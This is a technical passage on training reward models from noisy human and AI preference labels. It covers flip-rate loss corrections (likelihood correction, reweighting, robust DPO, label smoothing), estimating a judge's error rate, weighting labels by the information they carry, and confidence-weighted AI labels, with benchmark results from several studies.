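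Wang tested for overfitting on 154 knowledge questions from JudgeBench, which ask the model to write its answer letter five times in a row. He removed this instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which answer is correct. The model trained with reversed labels lost 13.6 points of accuracy, or about 21 questions. Four other Skywork reward models, including the Llama model trained on the 26 million pairs, lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. Wang took this as a sign that the model with reversed labels had overfitted to the format of JudgeBench, though not as proof of contamination. After the change, it also scored below the model trained without reversed labels, 66.9% against 70.1%, so its higher benchmark average, 88.6 against 85.8, is doubtful evidence that reversing labels helps.

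Wang also objected that nobody had used the models in reinforcement learning, and Skywork's researchers later added such a test. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained against the new 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat benchmarks, compared with 34.4 for one trained against the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model. AI judges score these benchmarks, so the gain doesn't show that people would prefer the policy's answers.

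### Standing among reward models in 2026

Skywork-Reward-V2 appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. In *Skill-RM* (2026), its 8-billion-parameter Llama model has the second-highest average over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, at 85.6, compared with 83.8 for a 32-billion-parameter system that judges by written criteria.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) also places Skywork's models at the top of its RM-Bench comparison, but the scores come from Skywork's own report. The paper's own baseline, Gemma 2 9B trained on the earlier 80,000 Skywork pairs, is more useful. It averaged 66.9 on RM-Bench, while Skywork reported 86.1 for the same base model trained on the curated 26 million pairs. The base model can't explain the 19-point gap, but the curated dataset is also 325 times larger, so the gap may not be due to curation alone.

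The models are weaker on instructions with exact requirements, such as a word limit. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model had the highest average over three benchmarks, 90.3, compared with 87.2 for a system that learns written criteria. On the precise instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, however, the Skywork model scored 64.1 and the other system scored 81.9.

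## Loss corrections based on each source's error rate

A filter like Skywork's requires a decision about every pair. A developer who knows only how often each source errs can instead keep every label and change the loss. The simplest method assumes that each source reverses the true label at a fixed flip rate $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair contains. For example, people might reverse 10% of labels and an AI judge 25%.

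### Two ways to correct the loss

Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap in favour of the response that a label names. If the reward model is right, careful people would prefer that response with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$. The source names it either because it is better and the label survived, or because it is worse and the label flipped. The probability of this label is therefore

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)$$

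The likelihood correction trains on $-\log q$ in place of the Bradley–Terry loss, $\ell(\Delta) = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$.

The reweighting correction keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label:

$$\ell_{\text{rw}}(\Delta) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(-\Delta)$$

For the judge with a 25% flip rate, the two weights are 1.5 and −0.5. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied this loss to DPO under the name robust DPO (rDPO) and showed that it works the same way for a reward model. Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. The source reports the true label with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and the opposite label with probability $\varepsilon$. When the two cases are averaged, the terms for the opposite label cancel,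 and the true label's loss has a coefficient of $\bigl((1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2\bigr)/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.

Suppose careful people prefer a response 70% of the time and the judge's error rate is 25%. The judge then picks that response 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), so the plain loss is lowest at a reward gap $\Delta$ of 0.41 instead of 0.85. The likelihood-corrected loss is lowest at $q = 0.6$, which requires $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$ and so restores the gap of 0.85. Reweighting restores the same gap by changing a label's target from 1 to 1.5, or from 0 to −0.5, which makes the average target 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7.

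Label smoothing has the opposite effect on the gap, although it looks similar. Eric Mitchell proposed the DPO version, conservative DPO (cDPO), in 2023. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, smoothing changes the targets to 0.75 and 0.25. The judge's errors have already shrunk the gap to 0.41, and smoothing shrinks it again, to 0.20.

The corrections agree on average but treat individual labels very differently. The table gives the gradient from one judge label at three reward gaps. A positive number pushes the model towards the response labeled as preferred.

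| Loss ($\varepsilon = 0.25$) | Model favours the other response by 4 | Tie | Model favours the named response by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Smoothed | 0.73 | 0.25 | −0.23 |
| Likelihood correction | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Reweighting correction | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Under the likelihood correction, a label that strongly contradicts the model has almost no effect, because a flip is the likelier explanation. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also makes the model's own errors harder to correct. If an earlier stage of training left a reward gap of 4 in the wrong direction, a human label with a 10% flip rate produces a gradient of 0.12, about an eighth of what the plain loss would give.

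Reweighting has the opposite weakness. Its gradient never falls below $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.5 for the judge, so a network that can memorise individual pairs can lower the loss without limit by widening the reward gap on every pair. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their loss pushes harder in the wrong direction on a flipped label than the uncorrected loss does, and they rely on most labels being correct.

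### Origins in classification and early preference learning

Both corrections are older than language-model training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) derived the reweighted loss for binary classifiers. Its methods reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted.

The 2013 version allows a separate flip rate for each class. In preference data, the classes are "first response better" and "second response better", so one rate per source is enough if the developer shuffles the order of the responses.

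*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) was an early use of the likelihood correction in preference learning. People compared short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random. Half of random answers are right, so this is the same as a 5% flip rate, and the probability of a label becomes $0.9\,\sigma(\Delta) + 0.05$. A mistaken click on an obvious pair then has a loss of at most 3.0, while the plain loss has no upper limit.

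*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, uses simulated teachers instead of people. One setting flips each answer with probability $\varepsilon$, and another makes answers less consistent when the two options are close. Most later tests use only the random flips.

### Estimating a judge's flip rate

A developer can estimate the judge's flip rate by having people and the judge label the same pairs. Let $h$ be the people's flip rate, $j$ the judge's, and $A$ the share of pairs on which they agree. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

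$$A = (1-h)(1-j) + hj, \qquad j = \frac{1-h-A}{1-2h}$$

If people flip 10% of labels and the AI judge agrees with them 70% of the time, the judge's flip rate is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Its accuracy is higher than its agreement rate because some of the disagreements are human mistakes. With 1,000 shared pairs, the standard error of the estimated flip rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so sampling error is rarely the main problem.

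The assumed human rate matters more. With the same 70% agreement, the judge's flip rate is 28% if people flip 5% of labels, 17% if they flip 20%, and zero if they flip 30%. To estimate the human rate, a developer can have two people label the same pairs. If both have the same flip rate $h$, their agreement rate $A$ satisfies $2A - 1 = (1-2h)^2$. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which would imply a flip rate of 24.5% for each group. With 70% agreement between people and the judge, the judge's flip rate would then be 11%, and its labels would deserve more weight than human ones.

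These formulas also treat real disagreement as error. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, two people who make no mistakes will agree only 52% of the time. The two-person formula would assign each a flip rate of 40%.

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) says the main obstacle to using these methods is that they require known error rates, or clean or repeated labels to estimate them. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues avoid estimation by trying several values of $\varepsilon$ and keeping the best. A developer with two sources would have to search over two rates, and the best pair might compensate for some other flaw in training instead of matching the sources' actual error rates.

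### The weight and information value of a label

Flip rates also determine how much weight each source should get. Let $y$ be 1 if a label names the first response and −1 otherwise, and let $\Delta$ now be the true reward gap in favour of the first response. Near a tie, $\sigma(\Delta)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + \Delta/4$, so a source with flip rate $\varepsilon$ names the first response with probability

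$$\frac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\frac{\Delta}{4}$$

The average of $y$ is then $(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta/2$, and its variance is close to 1. Dividing by the factor in front of $\Delta$ turns each label into an unbiased estimate of the gap:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{2y}{1-2\varepsilon}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{4}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

The best average of independent, unbiased estimates weights each one by the inverse of its variance. For a label from a source with error rate $\varepsilon$, this weight is proportional to $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which measures the information in the label. The estimate $\hat\Delta$ already contains a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the best weight on the raw label $y$ is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$.

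This factor is 0.8 for people and 0.5 for the judge, so a judge label should get 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, times the weight of a human label. It carries 0.25/0.64, or 0.39, times as much information. At these error rates, the 110,000 AI labels in the mixture of Arena votes and Gemini labels would carry about as much information as 43,000 human labels, nearly doubling what the 45,000 human labels provide.

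The likelihood correction automatically applies the weight of $1-2\varepsilon$ near ties, whereas reweighting gives the less reliable source a larger gradient. At a tie, the reweighted gradient is $1/(2(1-2\varepsilon))$, which is 1.0 for a judge label and 0.625 for a human one. With one source, this scale factor doesn't change the reward gap that minimizes the loss, but with two it changes how much each source counts. Multiplying each source's reweighted loss by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ fixes this. The table shows how much information about a small reward gap each approach extracts from the mixture.

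| Labels and loss | Worth this many human labels |
|---|---|
| 45,000 human labels alone | 45,000 |
| Both sources, reweighting correction, no source weights | 73,600 |
| Both sources, plain loss, equal weights | 83,500 |
| Both sources, judge labels weighted 0.625 | 88,000 |

The best weight adds only 5% over plain pooling, and reweighting without source weights does worse than no correction. Plain pooling shrinks the reward gaps, by a factor of 0.59 here, but the shrinkage is uniform and doesn't change the ranking of responses if every kind of pair has the same mix of sources.

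Corrections are more useful when the sources label different kinds of pairs, as in Constitutional AI. Suppose people prefer one response 70% of the time on both a helpfulness pair and a harmlessness pair. Human labels for helpfulness would give a reward gap of 0.66, and judge labels for harmlessness a gap of 0.41. The reward model would undervalue harmlessness only because the judge was noisier. Either correction brings both gaps back to 0.85.

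The figure of 43,000 human labels also holds only if the judge's errors are entirely random. By the earlier formula for the best AI share, a bias that shifts preferences by a quarter of a percentage point would halve that number to about 21,500.

### Tests of noise-aware losses

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested robust DPO with artificial noise. A GPT-2 model continued the openings of IMDb film reviews, and a sentiment classifier gave positive reviews a higher reward. The researchers built 10,000 training pairs, excluded those with nearly equal rewards, and flipped each label with 40% probability. They trained some policies with DPO and others with reinforcement learning against reward models they had trained. The table gives the average reward after 1,000 steps of DPO or reward model training.

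| Training labels and loss | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, plain loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, plain loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, smoothed loss | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, reweighted loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Reweighting recovered all of the lost performance for DPO and most of it for the reward model. When two responses are nearly tied, 10,000 labels with a 40% flip rate carry as much information as 400 clean ones. That amount may be enough when the reward depends on a single property of the text, but a general reward model has to learn many properties.

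The second test used Anthropic's human labels with no added noise. The researchers tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 gave the best accuracy on part of the test set. They measured how much each method raised a policy's win rate against the preferred responses in the dataset. With Llama 2 7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, the improvement was 45.8% for plain DPO, 39.2% for smoothing and 51.2% for reweighting. The researchers tuned the rate for the reweighted loss and used the same value for smoothing, which may have disadvantaged smoothing.

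The most direct test on reward models comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. Their unbiased reward model (URM) loss is

$$\ell_{\text{URM}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\Delta) + a}{\exp(\Delta) + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

Multiplying the fraction by $1-\varepsilon$ gives $q$, so this loss is the likelihood correction plus a constant. The team trained reward models with four losses on two sets of human labels, Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons, and flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels. They scored each reward model by best-of-N sampling with 20 responses per prompt, and GPT-5 compared the chosen response with the language model's default answer. The table gives the win rates for reward models built on Llama 3.2 3B.

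| Loss | Helpfulness, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Summaries, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 |
| Smoothed | 80.7 | 76.1 | 70.1 | 80.8 | 76.5 | 69.9 |
| Reweighting correction | 79.9 | 78.3 | 72.4 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 68.6 |
| Likelihood correction | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |

Qwen 3 1.7B showed the same ordering on average, with 63.9 for the plain loss, 65.0 for smoothing, 65.9 for reweighting and 70.1 for the likelihood correction. Across both models and both datasets, the likelihood correction beat the plain loss by 8.5 points with 40% of labels flipped and by 2.3 points with none flipped. The 8.5-point gain comes from noise that exactly matches the correction's assumptions, so the 2.3-point gain better indicates what a developer would gain on real labels.

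Reweighting barely helped these reward models, but in the same study it greatly helped DPO. It raised the average win rate of DPO policies built on Llama 3.2 3B from 71.4 to 84.7, close to the 85.9 reached with the likelihood correction. A gain in DPO is therefore weak evidence that a method will also help reward models.

Wang and colleagues also trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on UltraFeedback, which contains AI labels, without adding noise. The likelihood correction raised the win rate from 68.9 to 72.5 with Llama 3.1 and from 54.3 to 64.6 with Qwen 3. Reweighting lowered it to 63.6 with Llama and raised it to 63.9 with Qwen. Both models trained on the same labels, with the same flip rate, so part of the difference between their results must come from how each model trains.

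Both studies used a single flip rate for each dataset. Neither tested the case that matters most for mixed labels, in which human and AI pairs share one loss and each source has its own rate. In that case, the variant that Wang and colleagues call the normalised loss needs care, because it rescales the likelihood correction so that the largest possible gradient is 1. If a developer rescaled each source separately, with flip rates of 10% for human labels and 25% for judge labels, a judge label's gradient would be 1.17 times a human label's when the reward model scores both responses equally. The best ratio is 0.625. Rescaling the combined loss by one common factor avoids this problem.

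Other recent tests give mixed support. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that smoothing and reweighting slowed the decline of DPO policies, though performance still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used the likelihood correction as a baseline on three datasets with artificially flipped labels. The corrected model explained 12% of the variation on HelpSteer, 41% on UltraFeedback and 67% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The targets were scores of single responses, split into high and low, which fit the assumption of a fixed flip rate better than close comparisons do.

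Reward models can also tolerate a fair amount of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on graded preferences scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were random, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532, close to chance, when all were. With binary labels, making half of them random would give a flip rate of 25%.

Researchers often flip labels artificially so that they have a known answer to check against. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a fixed proportion of randomly chosen pairs as standard protocol, meant to represent noisy, subjective or contradictory human labels. Random swaps represent carelessness well but subjective judgments less well, because those concentrate on particular kinds of pair. The labels also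 contain errors before any are flipped. The study of optimal transport treats UltraFeedback as close to noise-free, but in *PLC-DPO* (2026) a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with no added noise. Some of those disagreements will be the reward model's own errors.

### High flip rates and obvious pairs

As the flip rate $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the labels lose their information and the corrections become unstable. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that robust DPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as plain DPO needs on clean data. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. They point out that dropping the factor $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$ from the loss keeps its variance bounded. But the useful part of the gradient then shrinks in proportion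 to $1-2\varepsilon$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is no better.

Small mistakes in the estimated flip rate also matter more when the rate is near 50%. If a judge's true rate is 25% and the estimate is 27%, the scale factor is 2.2 instead of 2. If the true rate is 45% and the estimate is 47%, the factor is 17 instead of 10.

The weight of 0.625 applies only near ties. For a pair with a reward gap of $\Delta$, the information about the gap in one label is

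$$I = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\sigma(\Delta)^2\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$, this reduces to $\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))$, which Liu and colleagues' survey gives as the information in a clean comparison. On pairs where 90% of careful people would choose the same response, a judge label carries 0.27 times as much information as a human one, compared with 0.39 at a tie. Where 99% would agree, the ratio is 0.20. Even a few random errors obscure the difference between a strong preference and a very strong one, and the judge makes more of them than human annotators do. On pairs with 90% agreement, the 110,000 AI labels would carry about as much information as 30,000 human ones. Unlike a fixed source weight, the likelihood correction adjusts for this as the gap grows.

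### Hard and easy pairs

Suppose the judge flips 5% of labels on easy pairs and 45% on hard ones, and each kind makes up half the data. Its average flip rate is 25%, which is wrong for every pair. If people are unanimous on all the pairs, the judge picks the better response 95% of the time on easy pairs, while a source with a 25% flip rate could do so at most 75% of the time. A loss corrected with the average rate therefore widens the reward gap between the two responses without limit. On hard pairs, the judge is right 55% of the time, and the same correction gives a predicted preference of 0.6, so a unanimous preference looks weak. Using separate rates for easy and hard pairs would also raise the average information per label near ties from 0.25 to 0.41 of a clean label.

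Difficulty also affects the estimated flip rate. Suppose half the pairs are easy and nobody errs on them, while on the hard half people err 20% of the time and the judge errs 50% of the time. The average error rates are still 10% and 25%, but the two sources now agree on 75% of pairs instead of 70%. The formula then estimates the judge's flip rate as 19% instead of 25%, because both sources make all their mistakes on the hard pairs.

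Liu and colleagues make a similar objection to giving each annotator a single reliability score, since the same person can be reliable on some prompts and much less so on others. A developer can estimate a separate rate for each type of task, but this requires more shared labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives every pair its own flip rate in a modified DPO loss. A pair gets zero weight when its estimated flip rate is one half, and the loss can reverse the label when the rate is higher.

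Those rates are hard to find. *PLC-DPO* estimates them during training. With 20% of the labels flipped at random, it assigned an average flip probability of 0.47 to the flipped pairs and 0.20 to the others. The model that provides these estimates learns from the same noisy labels, so its early mistakes could reinforce themselves. *PLC-DPO* reduces that risk with a warm-up and very little correction early in training. Extending the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

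Setting the flip rate too high can also do harm. Wang and colleagues prove that their loss still has the right optimum if the assumed rate is higher than the true one, and they suggest setting it high enough to cover the worst pairs. But they assume that people's true preference on every pair is certain. If people split 70 to 30 and make no mistakes, an assumed rate of 25% gives a predicted preference of 0.9 and a reward gap of 2.2 instead of 0.85. If they split 80 to 20, the gap grows without limit. The correction then has the same effect as rounding a judge's probabilities, because it treats the minority's view as error.

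### Shared and systematic errors

If people and the judge make the same mistakes, the judge appears more accurate than it is. In the example with 70% agreement and a human flip rate of 10%, if the judge also errs on every pair where people err, its flip rate is 40% instead of 25%. By the same formulas, its labels should get a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.625, and all 110,000 would be worth about 6,900 human labels instead of 43,000. Agreement data alone can't show whether the judge shares people's errors.

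If people and two AI judges make independent errors, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to solve for each source's flip rate. For any two sources with agreement rate $A$, $2A - 1$ equals the product of their $1-2\varepsilon$ factors, where $\varepsilon$ is a source's flip rate. Suppose the first judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, the second on 74%, and the judges agree with each other on 80%. Solving the equations gives flip rates of 22% for people, 15% for the first judge and 8% for the second. But suppose people actually err on only 10% of pairs. With independent errors, the judges would then agree with each other on only 65% of pairs. The extra agreement comes from mistakes the judges share, and the equations wrongly attribute it to a higher human flip rate. A loss correction based on these estimates would put too much trust in the judges, especially on pairs where they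 make the same mistake.

Systematic errors are worse than random ones, because a correction for random flips can amplify them. If the developer assumes that the earlier judge with a length bias flips 25% of labels at random, both corrections treat its preference of 0.7 for longer answers as a diluted version of 0.9, and so widen the reward gap in favour of length from 0.85 to 2.2. A flip rate doesn't show which responses the errors favour, so removing this bias requires human labels on the same kinds of pair, as a later section explains.

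*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) found a related failure in Dr. DPO, a method that *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced to handle flipped labels. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs with a high loss and has no explicit flip rate. The experiment trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on Anthropic's preference data, with labels flipped either at random or depending on the length of the responses. When 20% or more of the labels were flipped according to length, Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO. This is probably because, once the model has learned to favour a certain length, the correct labels that contradict this preference have the highest loss, so Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

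## Weighting each AI label by the judge's confidence

A fixed flip rate treats easy and hard pairs alike, but a judge that returns probabilities provides a rough error rate for each pair. If the judge gives its preferred response a probability of 0.9, the label should be wrong about one time in ten. At 0.55, the label is little better than a random guess. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) presents Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization, which turns this probability into a weight on each pair's loss.

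### A small annotator and its weights

The AI judge in their experiments is tiny. It is either OPT-125M, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, or Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers train it as a small reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, usually on 30% of a dataset's human labels. It then scores both responses in each of the remaining pairs. The higher-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and the reward gap gives a probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1. A larger model trains on these labels with the loss

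$$\ell_{\text{cw}} = -(2p - 1)\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The weight $2p-1$ is 0 at $p = 0.5$, 0.4 at $p = 0.7$, 0.9 at $p = 0.95$ and 1 at $p = 1$. If the judge's confidence is accurate, the label's flip rate $\varepsilon$ is $1 - p$, so $2p - 1$ equals $1 - 2\varepsilon$. This agrees with the earlier result that the best weight near a tie is proportional to $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

The larger models are chatbot policies, not reward models. They range from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters in the OPT family and from 1.5 to 14 billion in the Qwen family. The researchers trained them with DPO, robust DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs (HH-RLHF), OpenAI's Reddit summary comparisons (TL;DR) and UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they compared weighted AI labels with human labels on the same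 pairs and with unweighted AI labels from an earlier method. The "human" labels in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4's ratings.

An existing reward model compared each trained policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned model the policy started from. The result is the percentage of prompts on which the trained policy scored higher. For HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the reward model came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. The table shows results for the largest policies, averaged across the three datasets.

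| Policy | Loss | Human labels | Unweighted AI labels | Weighted AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT 13B | IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT 13B | Robust DPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen 14B | DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 14B | IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 14B | Robust DPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |

Weighted labels scored 3.3 points above human labels on average and 3.4 points above unweighted AI labels. When GPT-4 judged the responses instead, weighted labels again had the highest average in all six rows.

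A harder comparison trained the human-label policy on every human label in the dataset, including the 30% used to train the annotator. Among smaller policies, those trained on weighted AI labels still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, averaging 68.8 against 66.4 for OPT 1.3B and 70.6 against 65.1 for Qwen 7B. The exception was OPT 1.3B on the full HH-RLHF dataset, where the policy trained on all the human labels scored 71.9 and the weighted policy scored 69.9. With an annotator trained on only 20% of the labels, the weighted policy scored 70.3 against 69.7, a difference too small to mean much.

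Part of the gain over unweighted labels comes from better labels rather than the weighting. The earlier method trains its annotator as a text generator and infers preferences from the likelihood of each response. Annotators trained this way agreed with human labels on 55% of pairs on average, compared with 65% for the Bradley–Terry annotators.

The evaluation may also favour the AI labels. Each policy was first fine-tuned on the responses that its own labels marked as preferred. If the researchers then compared each policy with its own starting model, poorer labels would have produced a weaker starting model, which is easier to beat. Every figure also comes from a single training run. Afzali and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 5.3 points across three parts of the test set, but these don't measure variation between training runs.

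### Training on the most confident pairs alone

The researchers got the idea for the weight from an experiment in which they kept only the AI labels with the highest confidence. The table gives scores averaged over helpfulness, harmlessness and the two combined.

| Labels used for training | OPT 1.3B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% of AI labels | 70.0 | 66.9 |
| Most confident 50% | 67.8 | 64.0 |
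| Most confident 75% | 67.3 | 61.0 |
| All AI labels | 66.7 | 60.8 |
| Human labels on all the pairs | 65.7 | 60.4 |

Discarding 70% of the labels helped both policies. This is plausible because an unreliable label adds noise as well as information. Suppose the annotator is right on 90%, 65% and 50% of pairs in three equal groups, and that correct labels from each group would teach the reward model the same thing. Near a tie, a label with accuracy $p$ carries $(2p-1)^2$ times as much information as a clean one, or 0.64, 0.09 and 0 for the three groups. With the best weights, the information averages 0.24 per pair. With equal weights, it is the square of the average of $2p-1$, or 0.13. Keeping only the most reliable group gives 0.21 per original pair, so filtering does much better than equal weighting and comes close to the best weighting.

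Weighting labels by confidence removes the need to choose a cutoff, and Afzali and colleagues report that it beat filtering at the best cutoff. On the same three test sets, the weighted loss averaged 71.8 for OPT 1.3B and 72.7 for Qwen 7B. But on the whole of HH-RLHF, Qwen 7B trained on human labels scores 61.8 in the filtering experiment and 71.1 in the weighting experiment. That difference, for what looks like the same setup, is larger than most of the gains in the paper. Filtering gained 9.5 points over its baseline, while weighting gained 4.1 over its own.

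A comparison of four weight formulas is better controlled because it kept the same annotator. With Qwen 7B, weighting by $2p-1$ averaged 72.7, while weighting by $p$ averaged 69.4. The other two formulas, which used the difference in scores capped at 1, averaged 68.4 and 70.1. Weighting by $p$ is a mild correction, because a label with $p = 0.5$ still gets half the weight of one with $p = 1$.

These experiments use the 30% of human labels only to train the annotator, and the policy then learns from AI labels alone. A developer with extra human pairs would naturally include them with a weight of 1 alongside AI pairs weighted by $2p-1$, but Afzali and colleagues don't report results for that combination or for a reward model trained with the weighted loss.

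### Weights compared with soft targets

A soft target uses the same probability differently. Because $p = (2p-1) + (1-p)$, the soft-target loss splits into two parts:

$$\ell_{\text{soft}} = -(2p-1)\log\sigma(\Delta) + (1-p)\bigl[-\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)\bigr]$$

The first part is the confidence-weighted loss. The bracket is the loss from two contradictory hard labels on the same pair. It is smallest when the reward gap is 0, so it pulls the gap toward 0, and the pull is stronger when the judge is less confident. The only effect of switching from soft targets to confidence weights is to remove this pull.

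*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), a Google study of DPO, proposes a third use of the probability. It multiplies the reward gap by $2p-1$ inside the logistic function, so the loss is $-\log\sigma\bigl((2p-1)\Delta\bigr)$. The table gives the gradient of each loss for $p = 0.7$. A negative gradient means that training widens the gap in favour of the preferred response.

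| Loss | Gap of −2 | Gap of 0 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, no weight | −0.88 | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.02 |
| Confidence-weighted hard label | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Soft target | −0.58 | −0.20 | +0.03 | +0.28 |
| Scaled gap | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.07 |

All three losses that use $p$ have the same gradient, $0.5 - p$, when the responses score equally, so they are hard to tell apart early in training. At a gap of 1, the soft-target loss already narrows the gap, because it is lowest at a gap of 0.85, while the other two losses keep widening it.

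Soft targets have the better theoretical case for reward models because, if the judge is calibrated, training converges to the reward gap that human labels would produce. The confidence-weighted loss gets only the direction of the gap right, and it can exaggerate differences in confidence. Suppose people split evenly between the longer and shorter answers on some kind of pair. The judge also picks each side half the time, but with a confidence of 0.9 when it picks the longer answer and 0.6 when it picks the shorter one. Unweighted hard labels produce no preference for length. Soft targets average 0.65 in favour of the longer answer, which gives a reward gap of 0.62. Confidence weights give the longer answer 0.8 of the total weight, which increases the reward gap to 1.39.

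Experiments with policies suggest the opposite. The Google study trained PaLM 2 XS policies on labels from PaLM 2 L and measured how often their responses beat those of PaLM 2 L. The last task was writing step-by-step plans for everyday activities.

| Task | Hard label | Soft target | Scaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
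| Harmless conversation | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |

Soft targets did worst on three of the four tasks, and the gap was widest on plans, where many labels had moderate confidence. Yet the policies trained on soft targets were the best at classifying which of two plans the judge preferred. The accuracy of hard-label DPO fell from 94.0% to 61.6% when the test pairs contained responses from GPT-4 and to 66.3% when they contained responses from GPT-3.5, both of which were absent from training. The researchers' explanation is that soft targets reproduce the probabilities in the data faithfully, while a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer benefits from a stronger push toward good answers. PaLM 2 L supplied the labels, the opponent's answers and the verdicts, so the figures are weak evidence about human preferences. A reward model's task resembles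 the classification test more than the writing test, which is a reason to doubt that the advantage of weights in DPO carries over to reward models.

In Constitutional AI, Anthropic observed that soft targets worked better than hard labels for training reward models, but gave no figures. Soft targets can also fail in reward model training. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) covers reward models that score each step of a solution. Each step's soft label was an estimate, from eight completed solutions, of the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step. Soft and hard labels performed about equally before the researchers filtered the data, and hard labels were clearly better afterward. A correct step can get a label below 1 because the model made a mistake later, and eight attempts give only a crude estimate. How well a soft target works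 depends on how closely it matches what the reward model should learn.

### When confidence exceeds accuracy

Suppose a judge reports a probability of 0.95 on pairs where people agree with it 70% of the time. With soft targets, the reward model is trained toward a reward gap of 2.94 instead of 0.85. With confidence weighting, each AI pair gets a weight of 0.90 instead of 0.40, so it counts 2.25 times as much as it should relative to a human pair.

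Confidence weighting also changes the mixing ratio. In the mixture of 45,000 human and 110,000 AI pairs, raising the average AI weight from 0.40 to 0.90 cuts the human share from 51% to 31%. If almost every probability lies above 0.95, all the weights fall between 0.9 and 1, and the method is nearly the same as using no weights. The Google study found most of PaLM 2 L's probabilities in that range on the standard preference datasets, and built new, more closely matched pairs to get a wider spread.

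Temperature scaling is the usual repair. It divides the judge's log-odds by a single number $T$:

$$p_T = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

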